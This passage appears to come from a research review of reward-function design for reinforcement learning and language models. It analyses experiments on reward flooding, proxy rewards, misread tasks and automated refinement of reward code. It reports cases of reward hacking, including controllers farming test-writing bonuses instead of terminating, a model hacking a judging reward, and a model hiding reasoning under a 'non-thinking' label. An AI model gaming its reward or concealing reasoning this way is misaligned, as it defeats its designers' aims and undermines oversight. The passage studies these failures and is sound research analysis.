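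The test for overfitting was fairly lenient. A participant counted as having overfit if any function they rejected scored at least 20,000 points more than their final choice with any of three standard algorithms. Each score covered 5,000 training episodes, so the threshold was an average of four extra steps without hunger per 200-step episode. Some differences were much larger. Participant 20 rejected a function that scored 138,092 with DDQN, one of the three algorithms, and submitted one that scored 1,031. The rewards in the submitted function followed a similar pattern to those in the rejected one but were mostly 50 to 150 times larger. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged but can still disrupt learning.

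In a larger computational experiment, Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the true score. They then changed one setting and ranked them again. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Part of this may reflect a change in the best policy, since discounting affects how attractive a repeated bonus is. Changing the learning rate doesn't change the best policy, but the correlation was still only 0.11. With a smaller set of 107 functions, the correlation between the rankings for PPO and DDQN was −0.04.

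These results matter for any audit that selects reward functions by how well an agent trained on them performs. Wang and colleagues used PPO throughout, with one group of settings for grid worlds and another for continuous control. With a different algorithm, or with the settings exchanged, some of the functions sent for refinement might have passed, and others might have been sent instead. An auditor can reduce this dependence on the algorithm and settings by working out the best policy under each reward function directly, as Booth and colleagues did to judge validity. That is easy in a small grid world, but for a robot such as Hopper, researchers usually have to train an agent to find out which behaviour a reward function rewards most.

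## Experiments that change only the reward function

An audit can find a suspicious term in a reward function, but it can't prove that the term caused an agent's behaviour. To test that, researchers can train the same agent on the same task several times and change only the reward. If changing a term's weight changes the behaviour, the size of the reward mattered. They can also keep the weight and change the condition for earning the reward, to test whether it matters what the agent is rewarded for.

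### Wrong weights and wrong concepts

In 2022, Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards in four simulations: cars merging onto a highway, a government's response to an epidemic, insulin dosing for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on these rewards and varied how capable the agents were, for example by using larger neural networks, training for longer or allowing finer control of the actions.

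More capable agents usually earned more proxy reward, but for five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped abruptly once agents reached a certain level of capability.

| Fault | True reward fell | True reward did not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Too small a penalty for acceleration, for harm to health in the epidemic, or for jerky movement in Riverraid |
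| Wrong concept | Average speed instead of commute time; political cost left out; a health-risk score instead of the cost to the patient | An added penalty for shooting in Riverraid |
| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near the merge | None tested |

When the proxy reward was average speed, a small network merged its cars roughly as intended. A larger network stopped the cars it controlled, which let the human-driven cars go faster but greatly lengthened the average commute.

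Three of the four proxies with wrong concepts did damage, compared with one of the four with wrong weights. An agent may still do most of what the designer wants if its reward includes the right aims but weights them slightly wrong. But Pan and colleagues chose how wrong each weight was, and a larger error might have done more harm. Four proxies of each type are also too few to establish a general rule.

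Traffic control and insulin dosing both involve continuous actions, so these results show that a semantic error in the reward function can ruin performance on a continuous-control task. They don't show how often designers make such errors, because the researchers introduced these errors on purpose.

### Changing the size of a bonus

Wang and colleagues tested three sizes of a novelty bonus in DoorKey. They used random network distillation, in which one neural network learns to predict the output of another that has random, fixed weights. The prediction error serves as the bonus. It is large in unfamiliar states and shrinks as the agent revisits them. The table gives success rates over the last 100 of 3,000 training episodes, averaged over ten runs:

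| Weight of the novelty bonus | DoorKey-5×5 | DoorKey-8×8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bonus) | 99.8% | 2.3% |
| 0.01 | 100.0% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

On the smaller grid, making the bonus ten times larger stopped the agent from learning the task, so the harm came from the bonus's size. The smallest bonus did no harm, but it wasn't useful either, because PPO already solved this version without it.

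None of the three weights helped on the larger grid, where the agent did need help. PPO reached 100% there in the same number of episodes with a hand-written reward and tuned bonuses, so it could learn the task. Whatever its weight, the novelty bonus rewards any unfamiliar state, whether or not that state brings the agent closer to the key. But three weights are too few to prove that no weight would work.

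The large bonuses may have flooded the task, but success rates alone can't confirm it. The bonus also changes throughout training, which makes returns harder to predict and adds noise to the advantages. The weight of 0.01 in this table multiplies a prediction error of varying size, so it is not comparable with the break-even bonus of 0.0098 per step.

In *OpenReward* (2025), changing the condition for earning a bonus mattered more than doubling its size. A language model learned to judge long answers using tools such as search. It earned up to 1 point for a correct judgement and, only if the judgement was correct, a bonus of up to 0.5 for choosing the right tools. Doubling the bonus made no statistically significant difference. Removing it led the model to avoid the tools and judge less accurately. When the model could earn the bonus even with a wrong judgement, it learned to hack the reward.

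### The agent that kept running tests

In 2026, a student project at Stanford University produced a clear case of flooding in a task with discrete actions, repairing short Python programs. A language model with fixed weights wrote the code, and a very small neural network, trained with PPO, selected each action. This controller had eight actions: two kinds of edit, revising, critiquing, writing a new test, running the tests, inspecting the program and terminating. An episode ended when the controller terminated it or after 20 steps.

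The students compared three rewards:

- The sparse reward gave 1 point for terminating with all the tests passing, and nothing otherwise.
- The cost-aware reward was the same, minus a small charge at the end for the text generated and the tests run.
- The shaped reward added eight terms to the sparse reward, to encourage the controller to check its work.

| Event | Added reward |
|---|---|
| First test run after an edit | 0.02 |
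| Each fewer failing test | 0.05 |
| New valid test | 0.05 |
| New test catches an existing bug | 0.10 |
| Terminating without testing | −0.05 |
| Repeating an action | −0.02 |
| Syntax error | −0.05 |
| Writing redundant tests | −0.02 |

Five controllers were trained with each reward and evaluated on 29 other problems. All five trained with the shaped reward ended up solving none of those problems.

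| Reward | Problems solved | Share of actions that ran tests | Share of actions that terminated | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 73.6% | About 9% | 15% | 6.4 |
| Cost-aware | 78.2% | 8% | 19% | 5.2 |
| Shaped | 0% | 31% | 4% | 14.5 |

The controller has to terminate to earn the point for a working repair, but terminating also stops it from earning more bonuses. A new test that is valid and catches a bug earns 0.15 points. Before deductions for redundant tests, writing one at every other step could earn up to 1.5 points per episode, more than the repair earns. The controller would also have a reason to leave the bug in place, since new tests can't catch a bug it has fixed.

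Originally, the controller earned 0.02 every time it ran the tests after an edit. The students limited this bonus to the first run after each edit, but all five controllers still failed. The limit removed very little reward, presumably because running the tests twice in a row already incurred the penalty for repeating an action, which cancelled the bonus. The controller could still earn the larger bonuses for writing tests and the bonus for reducing the number of failing tests. This last bonus has the same flaw as the bicycle's reward, because the controller loses nothing when an edit makes more tests fail and could earn the bonus again by fixing them. The students didn't remove the reward terms one at a time, so it is unclear which of them kept the controller from terminating.

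Around the ninth of 62 updates, four of the five controllers solved 80% to 90% of a ten-problem sample. Three of them had dropped to zero by update 19 and the fourth by update 29. The fifth controller never solved anything. These four did not fail for lack of a signal leading to the goal, as they would with weak shaping, because they reached the goal before learning to do something else. A researcher who ended a probe run at the ninth update would have judged the shaped reward a success.

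However, the early peak did not require much skill. The language model repaired 79% of the programs in a single attempt without a controller, and a controller choosing actions at random repaired 48%.

The final score of zero also exaggerates how much the controllers changed. During training, they chose actions at random according to their learned probabilities. They terminated on 4% of steps, and episodes averaged 14.5 steps, so roughly half the episodes still ended with the controller choosing to terminate. The students removed this randomness for the evaluation, presumably by having the controller always take its most likely action. If terminating is never the most likely action, the controller then fails every problem.

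The highest-scoring plan under the shaped reward would still solve the task, by terminating with a working program on the last step. The controllers learned to delay termination but didn't learn when to terminate. This is consistent with the earlier point that PPO can reinforce a bonus before the agent has learned to collect it and still finish the task.

### Partial credit for the wrong thing

Designers can also make a reward denser by giving partial credit for nearly correct answers. This can go wrong even when the agent makes only one decision per episode.

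In *WorkForceAgent-R1*, Zhuang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained language models to use workplace websites. They treated each decision as a separate one-step task and compared the model's action with a recorded correct action. Their standard reward, which they call sparse, gave 1 point for a fully correct action and 0.1 for the right type of action with the wrong details. Correct formatting earned another 0.1. They compared this with a "fully dense" reward that gave credit for how closely the text of the action resembled the correct text.

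With text similarity as the reward, the average reward quickly rose to nearly 0.6 and then swung widely, while the responses shrank to almost nothing. The model kept repeating the most common action in its prompts, such as `click('a324')`. The action `click('a325')` matches it in 12 of 13 characters but clicks on a different part of the page. With a mixed reward, which used exact matching for the type of action and similarity for the details, the model wrote actions endlessly after the end of its answer.

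The reward failed because it treated similar text as a sign of a similar action. The agent repeated a common action, as it might under reward flooding, but each episode had only one step, so reward could not build up across steps. A smaller weight on text similarity might have made the reward less harmful, but it would still have favoured labels that happened to look alike.

Partial credit works better when it measures progress. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) trained models to put the pieces of a document back in order. It compared a reward that gave credit for a partly correct order with one that gave credit only for a perfect order. Llama-3.1-8B did about equally well with both, but a version of Qwen2.5-7B did much worse when only a perfect order counted. The paper suggests that successes were too rare for stable training. Eight pieces have 40,320 possible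 orders, so a model that guesses will almost never earn an all-or-nothing reward.

*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) studies language models that decide, for each question, whether to reason at length before answering. Under a simple reward from earlier work, a model in thinking mode earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In non-thinking mode, it earned 2 points for a correct answer and lost 1 for a wrong one. As training continued, responses labelled "non-thinking" became much longer, which suggests that the model was reasoning in them despite the label.

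Suppose the model is right with probability p whichever label its response receives. Its average reward is then p in thinking mode and 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 in non-thinking mode, so the non-thinking label yields a higher reward whenever p is above one half. Cutting the reward for a correct non-thinking answer from 2 points to 1 would remove this advantage, but it would also remove the incentive to answer briefly, so the reward has to measure the reasoning itself. The paper's full reward function adds terms to prevent the model from hiding reasoning under the non-thinking label, and with it the model seldom did so.

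### Fifty reward terms for mathematics

Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, compared many more rewards on a single task. They had a language model write 50 reward terms for solving school mathematics problems. They added each term separately to the same three base rewards, trained a fresh copy of a small language model with each combination, and tested each copy on 1,319 problems. The base rewards covered the format and the answer, with 3 points for a correct answer and −1.5 for a clearly wrong one.

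They ranked the terms by F1, a score that normally balances wrong answers against missing ones. Here every problem counts as right, wrong or unanswered, so F1 depends only on accuracy: if a is the share of correct answers, F1 is 2a ÷ (1 + a). Three terms did far worse than the base rewards alone:

| Added term | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for a correct answer, largest (5 points) with at most 30 words of reasoning | 0.059 | 3.0% |
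| 1 point if the correct answer is absent from the reasoning, −1 if it appears | 0.105 | 5.5% |
| 3 points for 100 to 400 characters of reasoning, −1 otherwise | 0.172 | 9.4% |
| None | 0.609 | 43.8% |
| Up to 3 points for writing at least three lines of reasoning | 0.787 | 64.9% |

Ahmadi and colleagues blame the failures on strong penalties that apply whether or not the answer is correct. This explanation doesn't fit their own descriptions of the reward terms, in which the worst term gives its bonus only for correct answers and the best term ignores correctness.

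Two of the failures are better explained by a conflict between the added term and solving the problem. Under the base rewards, a correct answer earns 4.5 points more than a wrong one. Keeping the reasoning between 100 and 400 characters earns 4 points, so a longer solution increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than about 89 percentage points. Leaving the answer out of the reasoning earns 2 points, so including it has to raise that chance by more than about 44 percentage points. Writing three lines, by contrast, rarely interferes with solving the problem, and the model trained with that term wrote about six lines on average.

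The length limit is at least partly an error of magnitude, because a smaller reward would let the model write longer solutions when it needed them. Penalising the correct answer wherever it appears in the reasoning is an error of meaning. The penalty was supposed to discourage copying, but it also applies to sound derivations, which normally reach the answer.

This arithmetic doesn't explain why the worst term did so badly. If wrong answers earn no bonus for brevity, a model that is right 3% of the time earns less under this reward than one with the baseline's accuracy, so the model was not hacking the reward. It wrote almost no reasoning and gave an arbitrary number. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that the pressure to keep reasoning short dominated training before the model had learned to solve the problems. A random combination of five terms that included this one reached only 2.4% accuracy,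 so the failure was probably not a fluke of one training run.

The model could earn each of these bonuses only once per answer, so none of the three failures is flooding by repetition. They show that a one-time bonus can also do great damage if it is large enough to compete with the reward for the task.

### Dense and sparse rewards on the same task

A denser reward can speed up learning without harming final performance. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. Both reward functions gave 100 points for reaching the target. The dense one also scored the direction and size of each turn, while the other subtracted 1 point per step. Across five training runs with each reward, the agents learned faster with the dense reward but eventually performed equally well with either.

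*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trained a language model to gain administrator rights on Linux test machines. It compared a plain reward for success with three variants, which added a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, a cost term, or both. At their best, all four versions succeeded in 87% to 90% of attempts. By the end of training, the version with only the round bonus succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 83% for the plain reward, and the version with both additions succeeded in 79%, compared with 87% for the cost term alone. Each figure comes from 100 test runs, so either gap alone could be due to chance, but finding the same gap twice makes that less likely. Any harm from the bonus came from haste, whereas flooding makes an agent delay. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found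 no significant difference in reward hacking on a coding task between rewarding each passed test and rewarding only solutions that passed every test.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tested whether reward density has a general effect on reward hacking. They trained agents in five environments with eight kinds of reward function, combining high or low density, high or low alignment with the true objective, and high or low complexity. They did 15 runs for each pairing of environment and reward function, 600 in total. They report 18.7% less reward hacking with dense rewards than with sparse ones, and 31.2% less with well-aligned rewards than with poorly aligned ones. Density helped more when the reward was also well aligned.

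These results are hard to apply when choosing a particular reward, because Shihab and colleagues do not define the two levels of density. Their automatic detectors may also be biased against sparse rewards. One detector checks for a drop in the correlation between the training reward and the true objective over 50 steps. A sparse reward is usually zero for all 50 steps, so the correlation is undefined however well the agent behaves. If the study relied on this detector to count hacking, part of the apparent benefit of density could be measurement error.

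In a separate sample of 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, Shihab and colleagues found hacking in 28.7% of Atari episodes and 16.2% of episodes with simulated robots such as Hopper. They attribute the gap to the difference between discrete and continuous actions, but the games and robots also have different goals and rewards. Their categories don't separate flooding from misreading, so the higher rate in Atari isn't evidence for or against the domain split.

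### Flooding in discrete tasks

The code-repair experiment adds per-step rewards to an event-based task, which is half of the swap that would test the domain split. The controllers delayed terminating when they could earn those rewards and finished promptly when they could not, although the task, actions and learning algorithm were the same. The form of the reward caused the flooding in this task. Together with the DoorKey examples, this makes it hard to argue that flooding occurs mainly in continuous control because of the domain itself.

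However, adding dense terms to a discrete task does not always cause flooding. The web agent and the mathematics models could not build up reward over many steps, and their rewards failed for other reasons. To judge the risk of flooding, it is more useful to know whether an agent can collect a term repeatedly before the episode ends than whether its actions are discrete.

A weaker version of the split could still be true if designers write more repeatable rewards for robots than for puzzles. These experiments can't settle that, because most researchers chose which faults to test. The search over mathematics rewards comes closest to measuring a failure rate, with three severe failures in 50, but it covers only one task and one model.

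## Experiments on repairing reward code in grid worlds

If a faulty reward function leaves traces in training, a language model might be able to repair reward code it wrote after seeing how an agent trained on it performed. Wang and colleagues built a procedure around this idea and tested it mainly on MiniGrid puzzles. They also removed parts of the procedure in turn, which gives some evidence of whether live warnings, general advice or better documentation accounts for any improvement.

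### The refinement loop

The language model, Claude Haiku 4.5 in the main experiments, reads a description of the task and writes a reward function in Python. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The software tries the function on dummy inputs in a restricted environment. If the function crashes, the model sees the error and can try again, up to three times.
2. PPO trains an agent with the function for 500 episodes. This is the probe run.
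3. The software measures the agent's mean shaped return and its success rate. If the success rate is at least 95%, the model makes no further changes.
4. Otherwise, a set of rules turns these measurements into written warnings.
5. The model receives its previous code, the measurements, any warnings and a fixed reminder about common failures. It then writes a new function, which goes back to step 1.

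The model can revise its reward function up to three times. A new agent then trains from scratch for 3,000 episodes with the latest version. A third revision gets no probe run before this full training, so the procedure would not detect whether it made the reward worse.

Only the two rules described earlier matter in practice. A return above 0.5 with a success rate below 0.2 triggers a warning of reward hacking, meant to catch flooding. A return and success rate both below 0.1 trigger a warning of weak shaping. A third rule is triggered when the success rate stops improving, but it requires more than 1,000 probe episodes, so it never applies to a 500-episode probe.

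Since neither of the two main rules can identify a misread task, that job falls to the code checks and the fixed reminder. The reminder in the first version of the study makes three points:

- do not add per-step bonuses;
- action 0 turns left and action 2 moves forward, so the numbers are not compass directions;
- a bonus of 0.1 may be too small, and the function should track progress by position.

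The second point guards against one interface error. None of the points requires the model to check that it has understood the agent's goal.

### One DoorKey reward and its revisions

Wang and colleagues published the history of one reward function for DoorKey-8×8. It began as the function discussed in earlier sections.

| Version | Main changes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 for the key, 0.25 for the door, 0.01 per step holding the key | 29% in the probe run |
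| First revision | Removed the per-step bonus; added a bonus for reaching a new furthest x-coordinate | 67% in the probe run |
| Second revision | Raised the door bonus to 0.3; tracked progress separately in each room; added a penalty for standing still | 78% in the probe run |
| Final function | The published code, described below | 99% after full training |

They attribute the flooding to the per-step bonus, which the model removed in its first revision. The flooding rule cannot have prompted this change, because it applies only below 20% success and the agent had reached 29%. The weak-shaping rule has an even lower limit, so it did not apply either. The model had the success rate and the reminder not to add per-step bonuses, so the reminder is the more likely cause of the repair.

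The final reward function is close to the original without its per-step bonus. Apart from the goal reward, the agent receives 0.2 for the key and 0.3 for the door, and loses 0.05 per step once it has stayed in one place for more than 60 steps. The function also records the furthest x-coordinate the agent has reached before and after opening the door. Wang and colleagues list this tracking among the key improvements, but the published code never adds any reward for it.

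The rise from 29% to 99% overstates how much the revisions achieved. The agent with the final function trained for 3,000 episodes, six times as long as the agents in the probe runs. Training an agent with the original function for 3,000 episodes would show how much of the gain came from the extra time. Each revision also changed several lines at once. Under the original function, an agent at the door with the key still earns more by finishing, as calculated earlier, so the per-step bonus may have slowed learning without making the wrong policy optimal.

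### Results on three puzzles

The full experiment included nine grid worlds, and three of them show how much the benefit of refinement varies. The first is DoorKey-8×8, discussed earlier. In the second, Key Corridor, the agent has to pick up an object behind a locked door, and the key is hidden in another room, according to the Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* page. In the third, LavaGap, the agent has to cross a room through a narrow gap in a strip of lava.

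The table gives the success rate over the last 100 training episodes, averaged over ten runs, with the standard deviation across runs. The LavaGap figures come from the revised version of the study.

| Reward | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor | LavaGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 2.3 ± 1.1% | 11.7 ± 5.3% | 64.4 ± 23.7% |
| Model's first attempt | 58.3 ± 47.3% | 31.2 ± 37.1% | 38.2 ± 19.3% |
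| Refined by the model | 97.6 ± 3.0% | 86.7 ± 28.5% | 54.4 ± 13.7% |
| Written and tuned by people | 100.0 ± 0.0% | 29.2 ± 17.8% | 63.1 ± 15.6% |

On DoorKey, first attempts had an average success rate of 58% with a standard deviation of 47 points, which is close to the largest possible for that average. Most must therefore have either nearly solved the puzzle or failed almost completely. The variation came from the reward code. When Wang and colleagues trained ten agents with the same reward function, the standard deviation of their success rates was only 0.3 points, compared with 47.5 points when they used ten different functions and the same random seed.

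On KeyCorridor, refinement beat even the hand-written reward by a wide margin, but not in every run. Eight of the ten refined functions averaged over 99% success, while the other two led to 19% and 50%. Luck in training may also matter more on KeyCorridor than on DoorKey. In a test that paired five functions with five training seeds, the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variance on DoorKey but only 50% on KeyCorridor, and the interval for the KeyCorridor estimate ran from 0% to 90%.

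Extra training does not explain the DoorKey result. Refinement uses up to 1,500 extra episodes for probe runs, so Wang and colleagues trained the other methods for 4,500 episodes as well. DoorKey agents then reached 4.7% with the task reward alone and 57.9% with the model's first attempt, almost the same as before. But on KeyCorridor, the longer training raised the first-attempt result from 31.2% to 54.8%, which removes over two-fifths of refinement's apparent advantage.

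The model may not need to learn from its mistakes to improve on its first attempt. If 58% of first attempts at DoorKey work and the rest fail, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts works is 1 − 0.42³, or about 93%. Wang and colleagues had the model write three reward functions, gave each a probe run and kept the best. The agents reached 92.3%. For KeyCorridor, the same calculation gives 67%, and the agents reached 60.1%. Refinement did better on both puzzles, but with ten runs per method, neither difference was statistically significant.

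### Warnings, reminders and raw numbers

The main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refinement, because the model saw the reminder about common failures only when it revised its code. A first attempt therefore had less guidance as well as no feedback. Wang and colleagues tested the guidance separately by removing parts of the revision prompt:

| Information given for each revision | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
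|---|---|---|
| Measurements, reminder and live warnings | 97.6 ± 3.0% | 86.7 ± 28.5% |
| Measurements and reminder | 87.6 ± 30.6% | 70.7 ± 42.9% |
| Measurements only | 68.6 ± 38.9% | 11.5 ± 10.1% |

The measurements-only prompt included the model's poor results and a request for better reward code, but no names or descriptions of failures. On KeyCorridor, agents trained with the resulting code did no better than agents without shaping, and worse on average than agents trained on a first attempt. Asking the model to try again did not help there without some indication of what might be wrong.

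Restoring the reminder raised KeyCorridor success by 59 points, with a 95% interval from 32 to 84. Adding live warnings raised it by another 16 points, but the interval ran from −14 to 47, so the warnings may have had no effect. On DoorKey, live warnings raised success by ten points, almost entirely because of one seed, for which the agent's success rate was 1% without them and 100% with them. The other nine runs without warnings averaged 97%.

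Wang and colleagues conclude that their list of failures is a major reason the reminder works. That is reasonable, but the reminder also explains what two action numbers mean and recommends tracking position. Either could help on KeyCorridor, where the agent has to explore to find the key, even if the model learned nothing from the words "reward flooding". Testing each line of the reminder separately would distinguish these explanations.

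### Does the flooding detector help?

Removing the flooding rule altogether seemed to improve the results on KeyCorridor. Wang and colleagues removed each of the three rules in turn and repeated the procedure with three seeds:

| Rules in use | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 93% | 71% |
| Without the flooding rule | 95% | 100% |
| Without the weak-shaping rule | 64% | 100% |
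| Without the rule for stalled progress | 97% | 18% |

Wang and colleagues suspect that the flooding rule gave false alarms and led the model to damage reward functions that were working. Three milestone bonuses of 0.2 add up to 0.6, so an agent that has learned every step but the last already exceeds the rule's limit of 0.5. The prompt then includes the warning "REWARD HACKING DETECTED", and they acknowledge that such strong wording may cause the model to overcorrect.

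But the last row of the table casts doubt on the whole comparison. The rule for stalled progress cannot apply to a 500-episode probe, so removing it should have had no effect, yet KeyCorridor success fell from 71% to 18%. If chance can produce a difference of 53 points between averages of three runs, it can easily produce the 29-point gain from removing the flooding rule. Chance could also explain the weak-shaping rule's apparent benefit on DoorKey, which is 29 points too.

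In a second test, however, KeyCorridor success rose from 53% to 74% when Wang and colleagues lowered the flooding rule's limit from 0.5 to 0.3, so that it gave more warnings. When they raised the limit to 1.0, success fell to 48%. With at most five runs per setting, these differences could be due to chance. The rule plausibly gives false alarms, but the experiments don't establish whether it does more harm than good.

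In five separate sets of KeyCorridor runs with the standard settings, refinement averaged 87%, 71%, 55%, 53% and 40%. The sets contained three to ten runs, and the smaller ones did not repeat the main experiment exactly, but the main experiment gave the highest average. Weighting each set by its number of runs gives an overall average of about 67%. Refinement still looks better than a single attempt with the same training budget, but by much less than the main table suggests.

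Longer probe runs may make the feedback more reliable. All three KeyCorridor runs reached 100% with 800 probe episodes, compared with an average of 40% with 500. But removing an inactive rule changed the results nearly as much, so the comparison needs repeating with more runs.

### Telling the model more, and less, about the interface

In the grid worlds, the reward function can read the agent's position, the object it is carrying, the number of steps taken and a short text description of each event. Wang and colleagues tested whether the event descriptions help the model write better conditions by removing them from both the prompt and the data available to the code, with five runs for each arrangement. Removing them lowered success by only 2.2 points on DoorKey and raised it from 55.2% to 86.8% on KeyCorridor.

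After reading the generated code, the researchers suggested that some KeyCorridor descriptions were misleading because they reported progress with irrelevant objects, and that the model had written conditions tied too closely to those descriptions. Without the descriptions, the model relied on the agent's position and the object in its hand. Picking up a key, for example, changes the carried object from "nothing" to "yellow key", so the code can detect the pickup without a description. This explanation fits a semantic misunderstanding, in which a correctly spelled phrase refers to an event that doesn't matter. But the 32-point rise comes from five runs on the same puzzle where an inactive rule appeared to add 53 points, so it may be partly luck.

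In the revised version, Wang and colleagues gave the model a complete description of the interface, covering all seven actions, the three numbers for each observed cell and every data field the code could rely on. Every accepted function then passed the automatic check for interface errors. The rejected attempts had failed for other reasons, so the check wasn't merely filtering out interface errors.

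This version of the experiment also compared first attempts and refinement more fairly. Both used the same interface description and the same advice on flooding, weak shaping and the meaning of the data. Refinement added only the previous code, the probe measurements and any live warnings. Wang and colleagues ran the comparison with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 and with DeepSeek V4 Pro on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, with ten seeds each.

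The effect of refinement differed between models and puzzles, and none of the six comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Without correction, six independent tests at the usual 5% level have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one false positive. Wang and colleagues also tried a population search, which tests competing candidate functions instead of repairing a single one. It was competitive with refinement when given the same four calls to the language model and the same number of training episodes.

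These results don't prove that refinement has no effect. Success rates for refined functions on KeyCorridor varied by roughly 30 points between runs. With that much variation, a standard comparison of two groups of ten needs a difference of about 28 points to be significant, even before correction. Still, the large gains in the main experiment came from comparing refinement with a first attempt that had a poorer prompt. Putting the documentation and the advice in the first prompt may provide much of the benefit without refinement.

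### How LavaGap's success rate changed

The first version of the study reported that refinement raised the success rate on LavaGap to 88.8%, about 25 percentage points higher than with the hand-written reward. The revised version reports 54.4%, which is lower than with the hand-written reward or with no shaping. Wang and colleagues attribute the new figures to "corrected task-success accounting" but do not describe the original error.

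The error could arise if software treats every episode that ends before time runs out as a success. That assumption is correct in DoorKey and KeyCorridor, where episodes end only when the agent succeeds or runs out of time. It would be wrong in LavaGap, where touching the lava also ends the episode, with a reward of zero, according to the Farama Foundation's *Lava Gap* page.

But the correction did not affect every kind of reward equally:

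| Reward in LavaGap | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Model's first attempt | 64.3% | 38.2% |
| Refined by the model | 88.8% | 54.4% |
| Written and tuned by people | 63.6% | 63.1% |
| Novelty bonus | 85.5% | 52.3% |

To record a success, the software more likely required an early ending with a positive reward on the last step than an early ending alone. With only the task reward, an agent that touches the lava gets zero, so the software correctly records a failure. But a novelty bonus is positive on almost every step, including the step into the lava, so the software would record a success. The model's shaping rewards could have the same effect if the agent received them for moving forward. If an early ending alone had been enough, correcting the software should have lowered the figure for the task reward too, unless those agents never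 touched the lava.

If this explanation is right, the measure of success depended on the reward shaping it was supposed to check. A probe run with the same fault could also have shown 95% success for a reward function that sent most agents into the lava, and that function would then not have been revised.

The corrected figures change the conclusion about shaping in LavaGap. Agents trained on the model's first reward functions did 26 points worse than agents trained without shaping, a difference about 2.7 times its standard error, so those functions probably did harm. Refinement reduced the shortfall to 10 points, which is only about 1.2 times its standard error and could be chance. Results were similar in FourRooms, where the agent has to find its way between rooms. Agents succeeded in 27.2% of episodes without shaping, 19.9% with the model's first attempt and 23.3% after refinement. In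 both puzzles, an agent that already finds the goal fairly often needs extra rewards less, and they can then mostly distract it.

### Valid code with the wrong meaning

Interface errors were easier to prevent than flooding. A complete list of actions and fields was enough to remove the errors that an automatic check can recognise, and the check gives a definite answer for each function. Flooding has no comparable check. Haiku added a per-step bonus for holding the key even though the original prompt specified one-time bonuses. A direct instruction not to use such bonuses probably led to the repair. The rule designed to detect flooding missed that example and may have raised false alarms elsewhere.

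However, a function can pass the interface check and still misread the task. KeyCorridor ends in success only when the agent picks up the correct object. Suppose the model writes:

```
if not state["paid"] and "picked up" in event_text:   # meant as "task completed"
    shaped_reward += 0.3
    state["paid"] = True
```

The code uses a documented field and gives the bonus only once, so it would pass both an interface check and a check for per-step bonuses. But an agent that picks up the key gets the bonus, and then nothing extra for picking up the object it was sent to find. In LavaGap, a bonus for each new column the agent reaches would also use valid data, but it would reward a step into the lava as much as a step through the gap.

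The success rate offers some protection against such mistakes. An agent that never picks up the right object has a low success rate, so the procedure prompts the model for a revision even if no rule identifies the fault. The model must then infer on its own that it misread the task, which may be why revisions based on measurements alone helped so little on KeyCorridor. This protection also depends on an accurate definition of success, which LavaGap apparently lacked at first.

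Even an accurate success rate can leave out part of an instruction. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) found that robots trained on rewards refined using such scores could deliver a package by throwing it when the instruction was to push it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports similar gaps between benchmark scores and intended behaviour. This is less of a problem in the grid worlds, because reaching a square or picking up an object is nearly the whole task.

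Measuring coding errors separately from behaviour shows which problems remain once the code runs. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) did this for rewards that language models wrote from descriptions of how an agent should behave. Some of these rewards were hierarchical, with separate terms for high-level choices, such as which ingredient to chop, and for the individual movements that carry them out. In all three test domains, the models made fewer coding errors with this structure than with a single flat reward. In one domain, Rescue World, agents trained on the hierarchical rewards followed the high-level instructions at an expert level in 77% of the runs that completed the task. In the other 23%, the code ran and the agent finished the task, but its behaviour fell short of what the description asked for.

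## Experiments on reward design in continuous control

In the grid worlds, the refinement procedure used the success rate as an independent check on the reward. Wang and colleagues had no such check when they ran the procedure on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and the flooding rule produced the false alarms described earlier.

### False alarms on HalfCheetah and Hopper

Because the success rate was recorded as zero, the rule triggered a warning whenever the mean return exceeded 0.5. Under Hopper's default reward, a robot that stays upright for a single step already earns twice that. Wang and colleagues report that the language model responded to the repeated warnings by removing shaping terms that worked.

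For these two tasks they replaced the rule with one based on the trend in returns. It compares the two halves of a 200-episode probe run and gives one of two warnings:

- the return is declining, if the second half averages less than 90% of the first;
- the return has stagnated, if the halves differ by less than 5%.

They also rewrote the refinement prompt to leave out the success rate, suggest bonuses for stability and for reaching certain speeds, and request that bonuses stay below 10% of a typical episode's return.

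The new rule ended the false alarms, but it can't detect flooding. An agent's return rises as it learns to collect a repeatable bonus, and a rising return triggers neither warning. If a Hopper agent learned to stand still and its average return rose from 100 in the first half of the probe to 600 in the second, the rule would classify this as healthy progress. It would also classify an agent as healthy if it earned more and more reward for height when the designer wanted forward movement.

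The table gives the mean return over the last 100 training episodes, with the standard deviation across runs. The returns in every row are presumably calculated with the default reward, since returns from different reward functions would not be comparable.

| Reward used in training | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Default reward | 1,864 ± 749 | 453 ± 104 |
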